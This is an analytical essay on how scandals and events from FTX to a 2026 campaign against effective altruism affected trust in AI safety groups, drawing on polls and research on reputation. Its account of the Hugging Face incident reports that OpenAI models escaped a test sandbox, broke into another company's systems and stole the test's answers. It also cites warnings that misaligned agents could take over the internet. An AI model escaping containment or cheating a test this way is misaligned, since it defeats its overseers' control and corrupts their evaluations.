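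The center gave up a communicator who could reach people outside its usual circles, which makes the separation a more convincing signal than a press statement. It would have been more convincing if the center had found the remarks itself before hiring him, because an outsider could now conclude that the center objected to the publicity as much as to the remarks.

Sherman remained active in the movement as president of another group, the AI Risk Network. After the attack, Weiss-Blatt cited a 2024 documentary in which Sherman had interviewed Elmore to show how activists raised the stakes. The center had distanced itself somewhat from Sherman, but his words could still damage other groups' credibility.

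### Experiments on radical flanks

Sociologists call the extreme wing of a movement its radical flank. Doug McAdam of Stanford told Duffy that such outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible, and that the anti-AI movement was gaining leverage even as people criticised its fringe. Experiments partly support this.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate faction, described the same way to everyone, and about another faction whose tactics or aims varied. Support for the moderates rose when the other faction used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence. Radical aims alone did not have this effect. The moderates seemed less radical by contrast,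 so participants identified with them more.

An earlier paper, *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), found in six experiments that people supported a movement less when its own protesters used more extreme tactics. The two results differ but are compatible, because extreme acts harm the group that people hold responsible and can help a neighbouring group they see as different.

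Which result applies to April 2026 therefore depends on whether an audience sees Moreno-Gama as part of the moderate faction or separate from it. Somebody who reads that he was a "PauseAI activist", as a few commentators called him, would see no contrast between him and the group. Somebody who knows that PauseAI had warned him and campaigns by petition might think better of the group. The experiments made the distinction easy by describing two separate factions, and participants did not hear a White House adviser say that the moderates had incited the radicals.

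Attempted murder by an unaffiliated person is also hard to compare with the actions of a faction that has a programme. A faction can press others to negotiate with the moderates by threatening to continue, which a man in custody is in no position to do. The experiments measured support soon after participants finished reading, so they do not show whether any benefit or loss would last.

### Signs of a lasting effect

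There is no clear evidence that the attack had a lasting effect on trust in AI safety groups. The polls that reporters cited in April asked people about AI, not about those who warn of its dangers. The state laws and election results of 2026 show no obvious setback either, but public hostility to AI companies favored the safety groups and could have hidden a small loss of trust. Laws and election results also would not show whether legislators' staff had quietly stopped returning PauseAI's calls. A survey that asked the same people the same questions about named safety groups in March, May and November could have distinguished a loss of trust in those groups from hostility to AI companies.

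## The 2026 warnings from AI company staff and the campaign against effective altruism

Three months after the attack on Sam Altman's home, the most prominent warnings about AI began to come from the AI companies' own staff. Voters and members of Congress noticed. The Trump administration and its allies replied that a network of donors with ties to effective altruism (EA) had orchestrated the alarm.

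### From July to September

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models, including an unreleased prototype, were responsible. Its staff had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's database. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

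People could believe this without trusting the AI safety movement, because OpenAI was reporting something embarrassing about itself, and Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before the two companies' security teams spoke.

A week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, it did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the SB 1047 critic Dean Ball, who had since joined OpenAI.

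OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a strong supporter, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the letter's authors had deliberately left the danger vague so that people with different views of the risk could sign. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was decent by 2024 standards but still too soft.

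Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and wrote that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private (Indulgexpress, *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

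Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet. This is less than a firm forecast, but because it has a date, critics will be able to hold it against him in September 2027. Amodei also wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

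Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay, according to Yeni Safak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*.

### What a resignation can prove

A costly signal is an act that burdens an insincere speaker more than a sincere one. The economist Michael Spence modelled the idea in 1973 using education. A degree can show employers that someone is able, even if that person learned nothing useful from it, as long as less able people find it harder to earn.

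Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Giving up the shares is evidence of sincerity because, although their market value was the same whether or not he meant what he said, a sincere researcher has more to gain by resigning. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shares were worth $1 million and the attention from a public resignation was worth $300,000. A researcher who thinks AI is safe would lose $700,000 by quitting in protest, and would stay. A researcher who thinks the work endangers everyone might also value a clear conscience and the freedom to speak at $1 million, and would come out $300,000 ahead by quitting.

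An advocacy group gives up nothing comparable when it issues a warning. Warning people is its job, and its donors may reward it for sounding alarmed. A sceptical listener therefore has good reason to give more weight to Coxon than to another press release from such a group.

The reasoning fails if the attention is worth more than the shares, because then both researchers would quit. Coxon's account on X was less than a week old and had no followers when he posted, so he could not have counted on worldwide fame, although he had already given *The Wall Street Journal* an interview. As he said, he no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. Since he accused OpenAI too, those shares probably gave him more reason to stay quiet than to speak.

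Coxon's sacrifice helps persuade people who doubt his motives, but it does almost nothing for people who doubt his judgement, because sincerity is little evidence that someone is right. He also produced no document and revealed no hidden incident. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." He could speak with some authority about his colleagues' beliefs, since on that subject he was more a witness than a forecaster. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and had its reputation to consider, supported him on that point in a reply.

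Resignations can also mislead outsiders about what most staff think. By a count of LinkedIn profiles that Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 16,000 employees between them. If one in a thousand is alarmed enough to resign, outsiders will hear from all 16, whatever the rest think. *Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence of opinion across the companies. Based on the same count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's had signed it by the first evening.

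People who signed gave up much less than people who resigned, particularly if their company endorsed the letter. Still, some signatories seem to have expected negative consequences. In a copy of the list from the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*), 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous.

The chief executives risked even less by making their statements, because a slowdown that binds every company leaves each in roughly the same competitive position. Critics suspected the statements were marketing, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei did commit Anthropic to one unilateral step, giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and Altman promised to match it. Mowshowitz had another reply to the charge of marketing, arguing that companies that wanted the public to hear about extinction would not discourage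 their staff from talking about it.

### Voters and lawmakers

Pollsters were surveying people within days of Coxon's post. Blaze News reported a survey for Politico by Public First, the London research firm, not the American political network of the same name. The other results come from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

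| Poll (2026) | Sample | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Politico, same poll | Same | AI development should pause to reduce the risks | 48%, with 31% for carrying on |
| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults | AI models will act on their own to harm people | A majority worry about this |
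| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | National | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | Same | AI companies should meet independent safety standards | 86% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Ipsos's national panel | There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |

The share of Americans who fear for humanity's survival is therefore 33% or 73%, depending on whether the pollster asks if they see a "high risk" or if they are concerned. Many people evidently think the danger is real but not very likely. They also had more ordinary worries, with 73% in the ABC poll seeing a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% a high risk of many lost jobs. In the CBS poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

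These polls measured belief in the danger, not trust in the people warning about it. Someone could have become worried by reading about the Hugging Face break-in without having heard of Coxon, let alone MIRI.

Voters were also paying more attention to AI. According to figures from the Democratic pollster David Shor that Mowshowitz quoted, AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Even after this rise, it ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, so a member of Congress could still lose more votes over other issues.

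Congress reacted more strongly than that ranking suggests. Soares told *Intelligencer* that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September he went to Washington to see one representative, and about six members came by to ask questions such as how much time was left. Soares has an interest in reporting demand for his advice, but other evidence also suggests that Congress was paying attention. By one hostile count, 27 members shared Coxon's post. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, as did the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. A sympathetic observer was impressed by how well most of the senators understood the Hugging Face incident.

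Those meetings are better evidence of credibility than 170 million views, because a legislator's time is scarce. They are also relevant to Soares's argument that frank warnings build trust. Representative Greg Casar had become convinced of the danger by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out ten months before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. But this is one case, and the rush of other members came only after the incident and the resignation.

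### The charge of a single network

The accusation that donors had manufactured concern about AI was three years old by then. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. That December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Politico also found that Google and Microsoft were among the funders of another set of AI fellows in Senate offices, so industry was using the same route as the safety donors.

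RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been open about the strategy. In 2017 he told an EA audience that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior ones could have great influence. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* revived the speech in September 2025 and cited an anonymous former defence official who accused him of placing like-minded people throughout government. RAND replied that he valued a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people into public service. The reply answered the general complaint but did not deal with the speech, in which he had addressed his audience as effective altruists.

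The following month David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to capture its regulators. The same week Nathan Calvin of Encode revealed that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI, which wanted his private messages about California's SB 53. OpenAI had subpoenaed several other nonprofits in its legal fight with Musk, saying it wanted to know whether he was funding its critics. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side but said it had no money from him. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great. By the spring of 2026 OpenAI faced similar questions from its own employees, who pressed it at a tense meeting in May to explain its links to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

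Coxon's resignation turned this dispute among specialists into a national one. DataRepublican, a right-wing researcher who maps nonprofit funding, recalled that influencers on X began to suspect a campaign almost immediately, traced the money behind groups such as METR, and kept finding effective altruists. The administration took up the theme in the week of 14 September. President Trump called fears about AI a hoax, and Vice President Vance called the industry's pleas for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Los Angeles Times, *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning*, 2026). The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026).

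A week later, a memo by a political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, obtained a copy. The adviser wrote that EA had built an "AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to some effective altruists' work on the suffering of farmed shrimp. The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the network, and also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX had collapsed four years earlier.

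### Which parts of the charge hold up

Many of the financial ties are real. *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article by amuseonx defending Sacks, lists grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, does much of his giving through this fund. It recommended $516,000 for Encode, $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. A donor who owns part of an AI company and funds groups that want to regulate AI companies has a conflict of interest, whatever his motives.

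The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, also linked effective altruism to the letter *Pacing the Frontier* and to the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, had given the letter organisational support. OpenAI had brought in METR and Redwood Research to examine what its models had done, and both organisations have founders and staff with long histories in EA. The Review concluded that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win public support for a slowdown.

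That conclusion needs evidence of planning, but most of the evidence is about who knew whom. The article lists EA Forum accounts, old jobs, shared housing and past relationships. It also treats the Future of Life Institute as Tallinn's organisation, although Anthony Aguirre runs it. In a field this small, such a list would look much the same whether people had conspired or just met at the same conferences. A funder who worries about AI will choose grantees who already worry about it, so their agreement doesn't show that he told them what to say. *Follow the Power* concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

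The critics' other main evidence was timing. The Stanford Review found it telling that Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face revealed the break-in, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, already had a bill when the incident became public, and then cited the incident.

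Critics also pointed out that Calvin, Kokotajlo and a third advocate shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes, although his account had no followers. The three advocates may have looked for the post after reading *The Wall Street Journal*'s interview, which was published 18 minutes before it, or Coxon may have told them in advance. Either way, their early shares do not explain why so many other people shared it.

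The most damaging finding concerned Coxon himself. Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, and he answered, "Not at all." Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley, later reported that a communications firm called DEY, whose clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been arranging his interviews. It cited two people and an email about an interview on 9 September (Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*). Coxon did not immediately respond. Hiring a publicist is ordinary, and he may have done so only after his post spread. The report also doesn't change the fact that he gave up his shares. But if it is right, he gave a misleading answer to a simple question, and a whistleblower depends on being believed.

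The organisations had mostly been more open than that. The letter's organisers named the two groups that had helped them, and AI Futures names Tallinn's fund as a main source of its money. FAR.AI, a safety research group, listed its principal backers when it announced more than $30 million of funding (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)). Critics could draw their maps so quickly because the groups had published much of the information. Still, people who see an expert on television don't see the disclosures on a website.

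The charge is partly right, because endorsements from connected groups should count for less than independent ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each independent endorsement doubles the odds that a warning is sound. Five of them multiply the odds by 32. If the five groups share their donors, friends and reading, and all rely on one original judgement, the odds only double. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and a congressional office that hears from Encode, METR and AI Futures in one week should not treat them as three separate sources. But the evidence for the incident doesn't depend on the network. OpenAI and Hugging Face reported it, and Hugging Face's chief executive concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI, a lesson few safety groups would endorse. Tallinn's grants also don't explain why the chief scientist of Meta AI signed the letter.

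### Keeping a distance

Several of the people under attack had already tried to distance themselves from EA. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said EA was "not a theme" of the organisation. These statements may well be true, but they left out facts anyone could look up, such as Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy. The memo listed those facts under the heading "The Anthropic knot". Outsiders who hear such a denial and then learn of the ties are likely to feel that someone dodged the question.

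It did not help with the White House, where officials already had doubts about Dario Amodei himself that his views on a label were not going to change. Curi and Caputo reported that, months before the memo, officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

Open Philanthropy has renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Foundations can have many reasons to change their names. If avoiding recognition was one of them here, the change didn't work, because critics already use the new name and grantees print the old one beside it.

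EA's own organisations took the opposite course. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement's ideas were strange enough for people to misinterpret them honestly, and that the movement could explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it good that EA had no spokesperson, even though "sometimes the story doesn't get told". For people with real ties to EA, saying who paid for what and where they disagree with the movement is probably more believable than a denial, because it concedes something, though nobody has tested whether it persuades anyone.

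### Did the attacks reduce trust?

Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, suggested that the attacks had backfired, because hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. Their evidence was the Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Interviewers finished that poll on 15 September, the second day of the administration's campaign, so it can hardly show the campaign's effect. The later polls also found widespread concern, which rules out a sudden collapse in concern about AI. None of these polls measured trust in effective altruists or AI safety groups.

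The campaign probably had its largest effect on people who had never heard of EA. Their unfamiliarity with it had protected the movement after FTX, but in 2026 the administration introduced them to the name along with a hostile description. People who first heard of "effective altruism" from the Pentagon may remain as worried about AI as before but discount a warning if someone labels the speaker an effective altruist.

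The attention had mixed results among better-informed readers. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026), a leader in *The Economist* that the Hindustan Times also carried, called the administration's attacks too crude and credited effective altruists with repeatedly predicting AI's rapid progress. It also called the movement dangerous, because many of its followers in Silicon Valley think that only they can be trusted with the technology. The OpenAI board had left behind much the same combination of praise for effective altruists' competence and distrust of their claim to power in 2023.

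Polls show some signs of a split by party. In mid-September, 34% of people on the right and 43% on the left told Politico's pollsters that AI posed a significant risk to humanity or would almost certainly destroy it, a gap of 9 points. In October, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats told the ABC poll that the risk of extinction was high, a gap of 16 points. The gap may have widened as Trump's supporters heard him call the danger a hoax. But Politico sorted people by their 2024 vote and ABC by party, and the questions differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Between the two polls, CBS found that views did not closely follow party. Even so, EA is an easy target for partisan attack because about 70% of its members lean left.

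Republican politicians had not united behind the campaign by the autumn. Moran had co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, the conservative senator Josh Hawley brought a slide about Hugging Face to the Senate hearing, and Steve Bannon agreed with Bernie Sanders that going ahead without a plan was too dangerous. The administration had also been divided. In May, according to Mint, Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap an order that would have subjected AI models to government review. This displeased the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary, who feared AI-led attacks on banks. Advocates need such Republicans more than a friendly majority in the polls, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate.

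## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases are weaker evidence than seven unrelated ones would be, because memories of one episode affected how people reacted to the next. News articles about the 2023 OpenAI crisis often mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, and the White House memo of September 2026 named him almost four years after his exchange collapsed.

| Case | Audience most affected | Direction of the effect | How long it lasted | How it spread | Strength of evidence |
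|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX, 2022 | EA members and people about to join | Down | Satisfaction was still lower a year later, and pledges probably remained below their old level in 2025 | Through the name "effective altruism" | Fair for members, weak for lawmakers |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Investors and employees | Down | The lost board seats did not come back | Through two directors' ties to EA | Strong for lost control, weak for trust |
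| Pause letter, 2023 | Technology commentators | Mixed: wide attention, then the charge of crying wolf | Critics still made the charge in late 2024 | Readers assumed every signatory expected doom | Weak |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Legislators and open-source developers | Unclear | A narrower law passed within a year | Through the sponsors and the "science fiction" label | Good for votes, almost none for trust |
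| RAISE Act and elections, 2025–26 | Candidates and their donors | Mixed: some wins, more doubt about motives | Too early to tell | Through Anthropic's money | Good for results, weak for causes |
| Attack on Altman's home, 2026 | People already hostile to "doomers" | Down, if it changed at all | No lasting effect found | Through a chat server and the word "doomer" | Very weak |
| Staff warnings and the campaign against EA, 2026 | Congress and the administration's supporters | Up for belief in the danger, probably down for the EA label | Too early to tell | Through lists of donors and old jobs | Fair for belief in the danger, none for trust in the groups |

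FTX is the only episode after which researchers tried to measure opinion of the movement itself. For the other episodes, the evidence consists of votes, polls about AI and statements by prominent people.

### Patterns and their exceptions

People close to the movement seem to have reacted most strongly. After FTX, many effective altruists lost trust in their leaders, while most Americans had no opinion of effective altruism to revise. Among regular charity donors between 2013 and 2020, bad publicity likewise reduced gifts most from those who gave most often. In *Pulse 2024*, only nine respondents alluded to FTX when they explained what effective altruism was, but all nine viewed effective altruism negatively, and they made up over half of the respondents with a negative view.

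But closeness does not predict who lost most within the movement. Rethink Priorities found no significant difference between highly engaged members and the rest in how far their satisfaction fell. And the OpenAI board lost the trust of investors and employees, few of whom had been effective altruists. Like EA's members, they knew whom to blame and had something to lose, and these two factors fit both cases better than closeness does.

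Silence looks harmful too. OpenAI's directors gave no examples of Altman's conduct and lost within days. EA's leaders cited legal advice for their silence after FTX, and a year later trust in the main EA organisations had slipped slightly further. In Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, 41% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that EA had a vacuum of leadership, and 22% disagreed. But speaking promptly doesn't always help. Safety groups condemned the attack on Altman's home at once, and a White House adviser still blamed the "doomers" two days later. Jacob Coxon may have done himself more harm by answering a question on television than he would have by declining to. People also tend to go quiet when the facts are bad or a lawsuit is likely, so silent organisations would probably lose more trust than talkative ones even if the silence did no damage.

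Later evidence did little to help OpenAI's former directors, although much of it supported their complaint. By contrast, a year after critics mocked SB 1047's scenarios, an expert group's report led to a law that mentions loss of control. The report may have had more effect because it addressed what legislators had doubted, which was whether the risks were real enough to legislate on. Testimony about Altman's honesty didn't address the criticism that the directors had botched his dismissal.

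New capabilities seem to affect whether people believe AI is dangerous, but they probably have less effect than advocates' conduct on whom people trust to deal with the danger. ChatGPT drew officials' attention to AI in the middle of the FTX scandal, and members of Congress sought out Nate Soares only after an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face. But attention to AI risk had been rising for a year when OpenAI's directors fired Altman, and they still lost their seats because of how they had gone about it. None of the polls taken in the autumn of 2026 covered the question of trust.

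### Opposite lessons from FTX and OpenAI

After the OpenAI crisis, the blogger Scott Alexander, who considers himself an effective altruist, listed the advice people had given the movement after each of its two biggest disasters and pointed out that the two sets contradict each other.

| Problem | Advice after FTX | Advice after OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A celebrated founder seems deceptive | Speak up quickly, even without proof | Accuse nobody without proof |
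| The power of the board | Companies need strong boards, and FTX had none at all | Strong boards are dangerous and should be cautious |
| A scandal breaks | Say nothing until a good lawyer agrees | Tell your side immediately |
| Principle or strategy | Do what is plainly right and stop calculating | Learn corporate politics or lose |

Alexander accepted that effective altruists had made mistakes both times. But he argued that people who rewrite their rules after every disaster will swing from one mistake to its opposite and back. He advised changing one's mind only a little after a single event, even a huge one, and developing judgement from many different cases. He thought the United States had made this error after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it went from missing one plot to suspecting plots everywhere, and invaded Iraq partly because of a plot that did not exist.

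A person who has seen few cases should learn more from a new one than a person who has seen many. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investor has watched ten boards confront a founder on incomplete evidence, and five succeeded. If an eleventh confrontation goes badly, her estimate of the chance of success should fall from 50% to 45%. For someone who had seen only one success and one failure, a third case that went badly should lower the estimate from 50% to 33%. In 2023 hardly anyone in the AI safety movement had experience governing a large AI company, so the movement had reason to learn more from the OpenAI crisis than Alexander's advice implies. A single disaster can also show how bad things may get, even if it is weak evidence of how often they go wrong.

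One effective altruist objected that Alexander had caricatured the criticism, and the two sets of advice do conflict less when applied to what people actually did. Some EA leaders had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried well before 2022, and EA organisations kept promoting him. OpenAI's directors acted on a memo that relied mainly on one executive, and did not interview the people it described. Both failures fit the rule that leaders should investigate such complaints early and thoroughly before deciding whether to confront anyone. That is sensible advice, but FTX and OpenAI are poor evidence for it, because almost any two cases will fit some rule once the outcomes are known.

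### Comparing the exposed with the unexposed

Scandals are common enough in science, religion and charity for researchers to study hundreds or thousands at a time. The better studies compare a group that a scandal touched with a similar group that it did not, before and after the news. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

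Suppose donations to charities linked to a scandal fall from 100 to 90, while donations to similar, unlinked charities rise from 100 to 105. A before-and-after comparison gives a loss of 10. The better estimate is 15, because donations to the linked charities would presumably have grown by 5 too. This assumes that, without the scandal, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether donations to the two groups moved together in earlier years.

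Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, tested whether scientists who learn that a paper is false also stop citing other people's work on the same subject. For 1,104 retracted papers, mostly biomedical, they used the keywords that professional indexers assign to each article to find about 60,000 related papers published before the retraction. They compared these with 110,000 other articles from the same journals and periods. After a retraction, the related papers received 6% fewer citations on average than expected from the comparison articles, and the gap grew over time. Retracted papers themselves lose over 60% of their citations, so the related papers' loss was about a tenth as large. New publications and federal research funding in the affected fields also declined.

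Scientists might have had good reason to move away if the retraction showed that a line of research was less promising than it had seemed, but Azoulay and his co-authors found signs that they were also protecting their own reputations. Related papers lost more citations when the retraction involved fraud than when it followed an honest mistake, even if the withdrawn results were equally worthless. Scientists working in industry, who have less to gain from academic status, reacted much less than university researchers. Retractions for plagiarism or a publisher's error had no broad effect on the field.

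*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found that when scientists had a paper retracted, their earlier papers lost about 10% of their citations. Eminent scientists lost more than obscure ones when the retraction was for misconduct, but not when it was for an honest mistake. The misconduct result runs against Hollander's idea that people judge an offence less harshly when the offender has high standing.

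Experiments on nonprofits support the same conclusion. UQ Business School (2020) describes three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people read about an organisation guilty of fraud, exploitation of women or unethical labour practices. Nonprofits lost more trust than companies did, because people had expected better of them. This contradicts the idea that a moral reputation works as a "trust bank", which would lead people to forgive a nonprofit more readily. An audience's goodwill may protect a speaker who is eccentric or mistaken but make dishonesty more damaging. That is awkward for effective altruism, whose appeal is that its members take doing good unusually seriously.

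### How far distrust spreads and how long it lasts

Bystanders can suffer much more than the neighbours of a retracted paper did. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang) examines the 2008 contamination scandal in China's dairy industry. The contaminated firms' export revenue fell by 84% relative to the national industrial trend, and the effect on uncontaminated firms was 64% as large. Foreign buyers could easily see that a product was Chinese, but probably found it hard to tell which producer had been careful. Those are the conditions under which an audience in Tirole's model judges members by their group.

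Among charities, the effect seems to depend on whether donors know which organisations belong together. Grant and Potoski (2013), in *Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Charities*, examined 3,120 American charities between 1993 and 2008. The website Charity Navigator rates charities from zero to four stars and lists similar ones at the bottom of each charity's page. When the average published rating of a charity's peers rose or fell by one star, its own donations moved about 3.6% in the same direction. Grant and Potoski also used public tax forms, the source of the ratings, to calculate the stars that unrated charities would have received. Among those charities, peer quality made no difference to donations.

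The critics who mapped EA's donors and grantees in 2026 may have led people to see AI safety organisations as a group, as Charity Navigator's lists did with charities. Few voters or congressional staff would otherwise have grouped Encode, METR and the AI Futures Project together. A shared name can have the same effect. *Once bitten, twice shy* reports six studies in which people who had seen a betrayal became less willing to trust a new organisation, but only if it belonged, at least in name, to the same group as the offender.

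Bad news about one organisation can also help others like it. *Spillovers in the Charitable Market* (Xu, 2022) used media coverage to identify large shocks to charities' reputations and compared mission statements to find similar charities. A negative shock to one charity raised donations to similar ones, presumably because donors who cared about the cause took their money elsewhere. This effect did not appear when charities were grouped by sector, the more usual method. *Substitution and Stigma* (Hungerman, 2011) also found switching after the Catholic Church's sexual abuse scandal. The Church lost about two million members, and by a rough estimate other faiths gained more than $3 billion in donations. But those who left often chose something very different. Baptist churches gained significantly, while the Episcopal Church, which is much closer to Catholicism, did not.

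Both effects could have followed FTX's collapse if donors avoided the name "effective altruism" but still paid for the work. Fundraisers in 2023 found it harder to raise money for the movement itself than for particular causes, which fits this explanation.

*Losing my religion* (Bottan and Perez-Truglia, 2015), the longest follow-up, also concerns the Catholic scandals and uses the dates and addresses of 3,024 of them between 1980 and 2010. Most of the alleged abuse had happened decades before the news broke, which helps to separate the effect of the revelation from that of the abuse. Religious participation fell by 3% in the postal district where a scandal occurred, equivalent to about 9% of its Catholics, and charitable giving fell by 1.3%. Neither had recovered more than ten years later. Effects were small in neighbouring districts and absent beyond them. The lost donations were about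 ten times the Church's direct costs, such as lawsuits.

A loss that persists for a decade does not fit the steady decay in the stock equation. Bottan and Perez-Truglia favor a social explanation for the lower giving, in which people who leave a congregation no longer see the friends or hear the appeals that prompted them to donate. EA's pledges may also depend on contact, because existing pledgers recruit new ones and many stopped speaking up after FTX. Churchgoers' attendance fell more than their belief. They found no significant fall in belief in God, although their data could not exclude a small one. Many EA members likewise kept the principles but stopped using the name.

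### When everybody hears the news

When a scandal reaches a whole country at once, researchers have no unexposed group to compare with the people who heard about it. In November 2009 hackers took more than 1,000 emails from the climate research unit at the University of East Anglia. Critics said the messages showed scientists conspiring to manipulate data, but several investigations found no support for this. Researchers still disagree about how the episode, known as "Climategate", affected trust.

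*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found that Americans' trust in climate scientists had fallen significantly. An earlier working paper of the same name attributed the loss mainly to conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. By contrast, *Trust in Scientists* (Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group) reports that 72% of Americans had at least moderate trust in environmental scientists in 2006 and 74% in 2020. In June 2010, about a third of Americans remembered hearing of the emails, and 71% of that third recalled no details. Only 9% of Americans said the affair showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

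Readings 14 years apart can miss a fall and recovery in between, and a decline from 2008 to 2010 could have had other causes, such as the recession. A temporary loss, mostly among conservatives, would fit both sets of figures.

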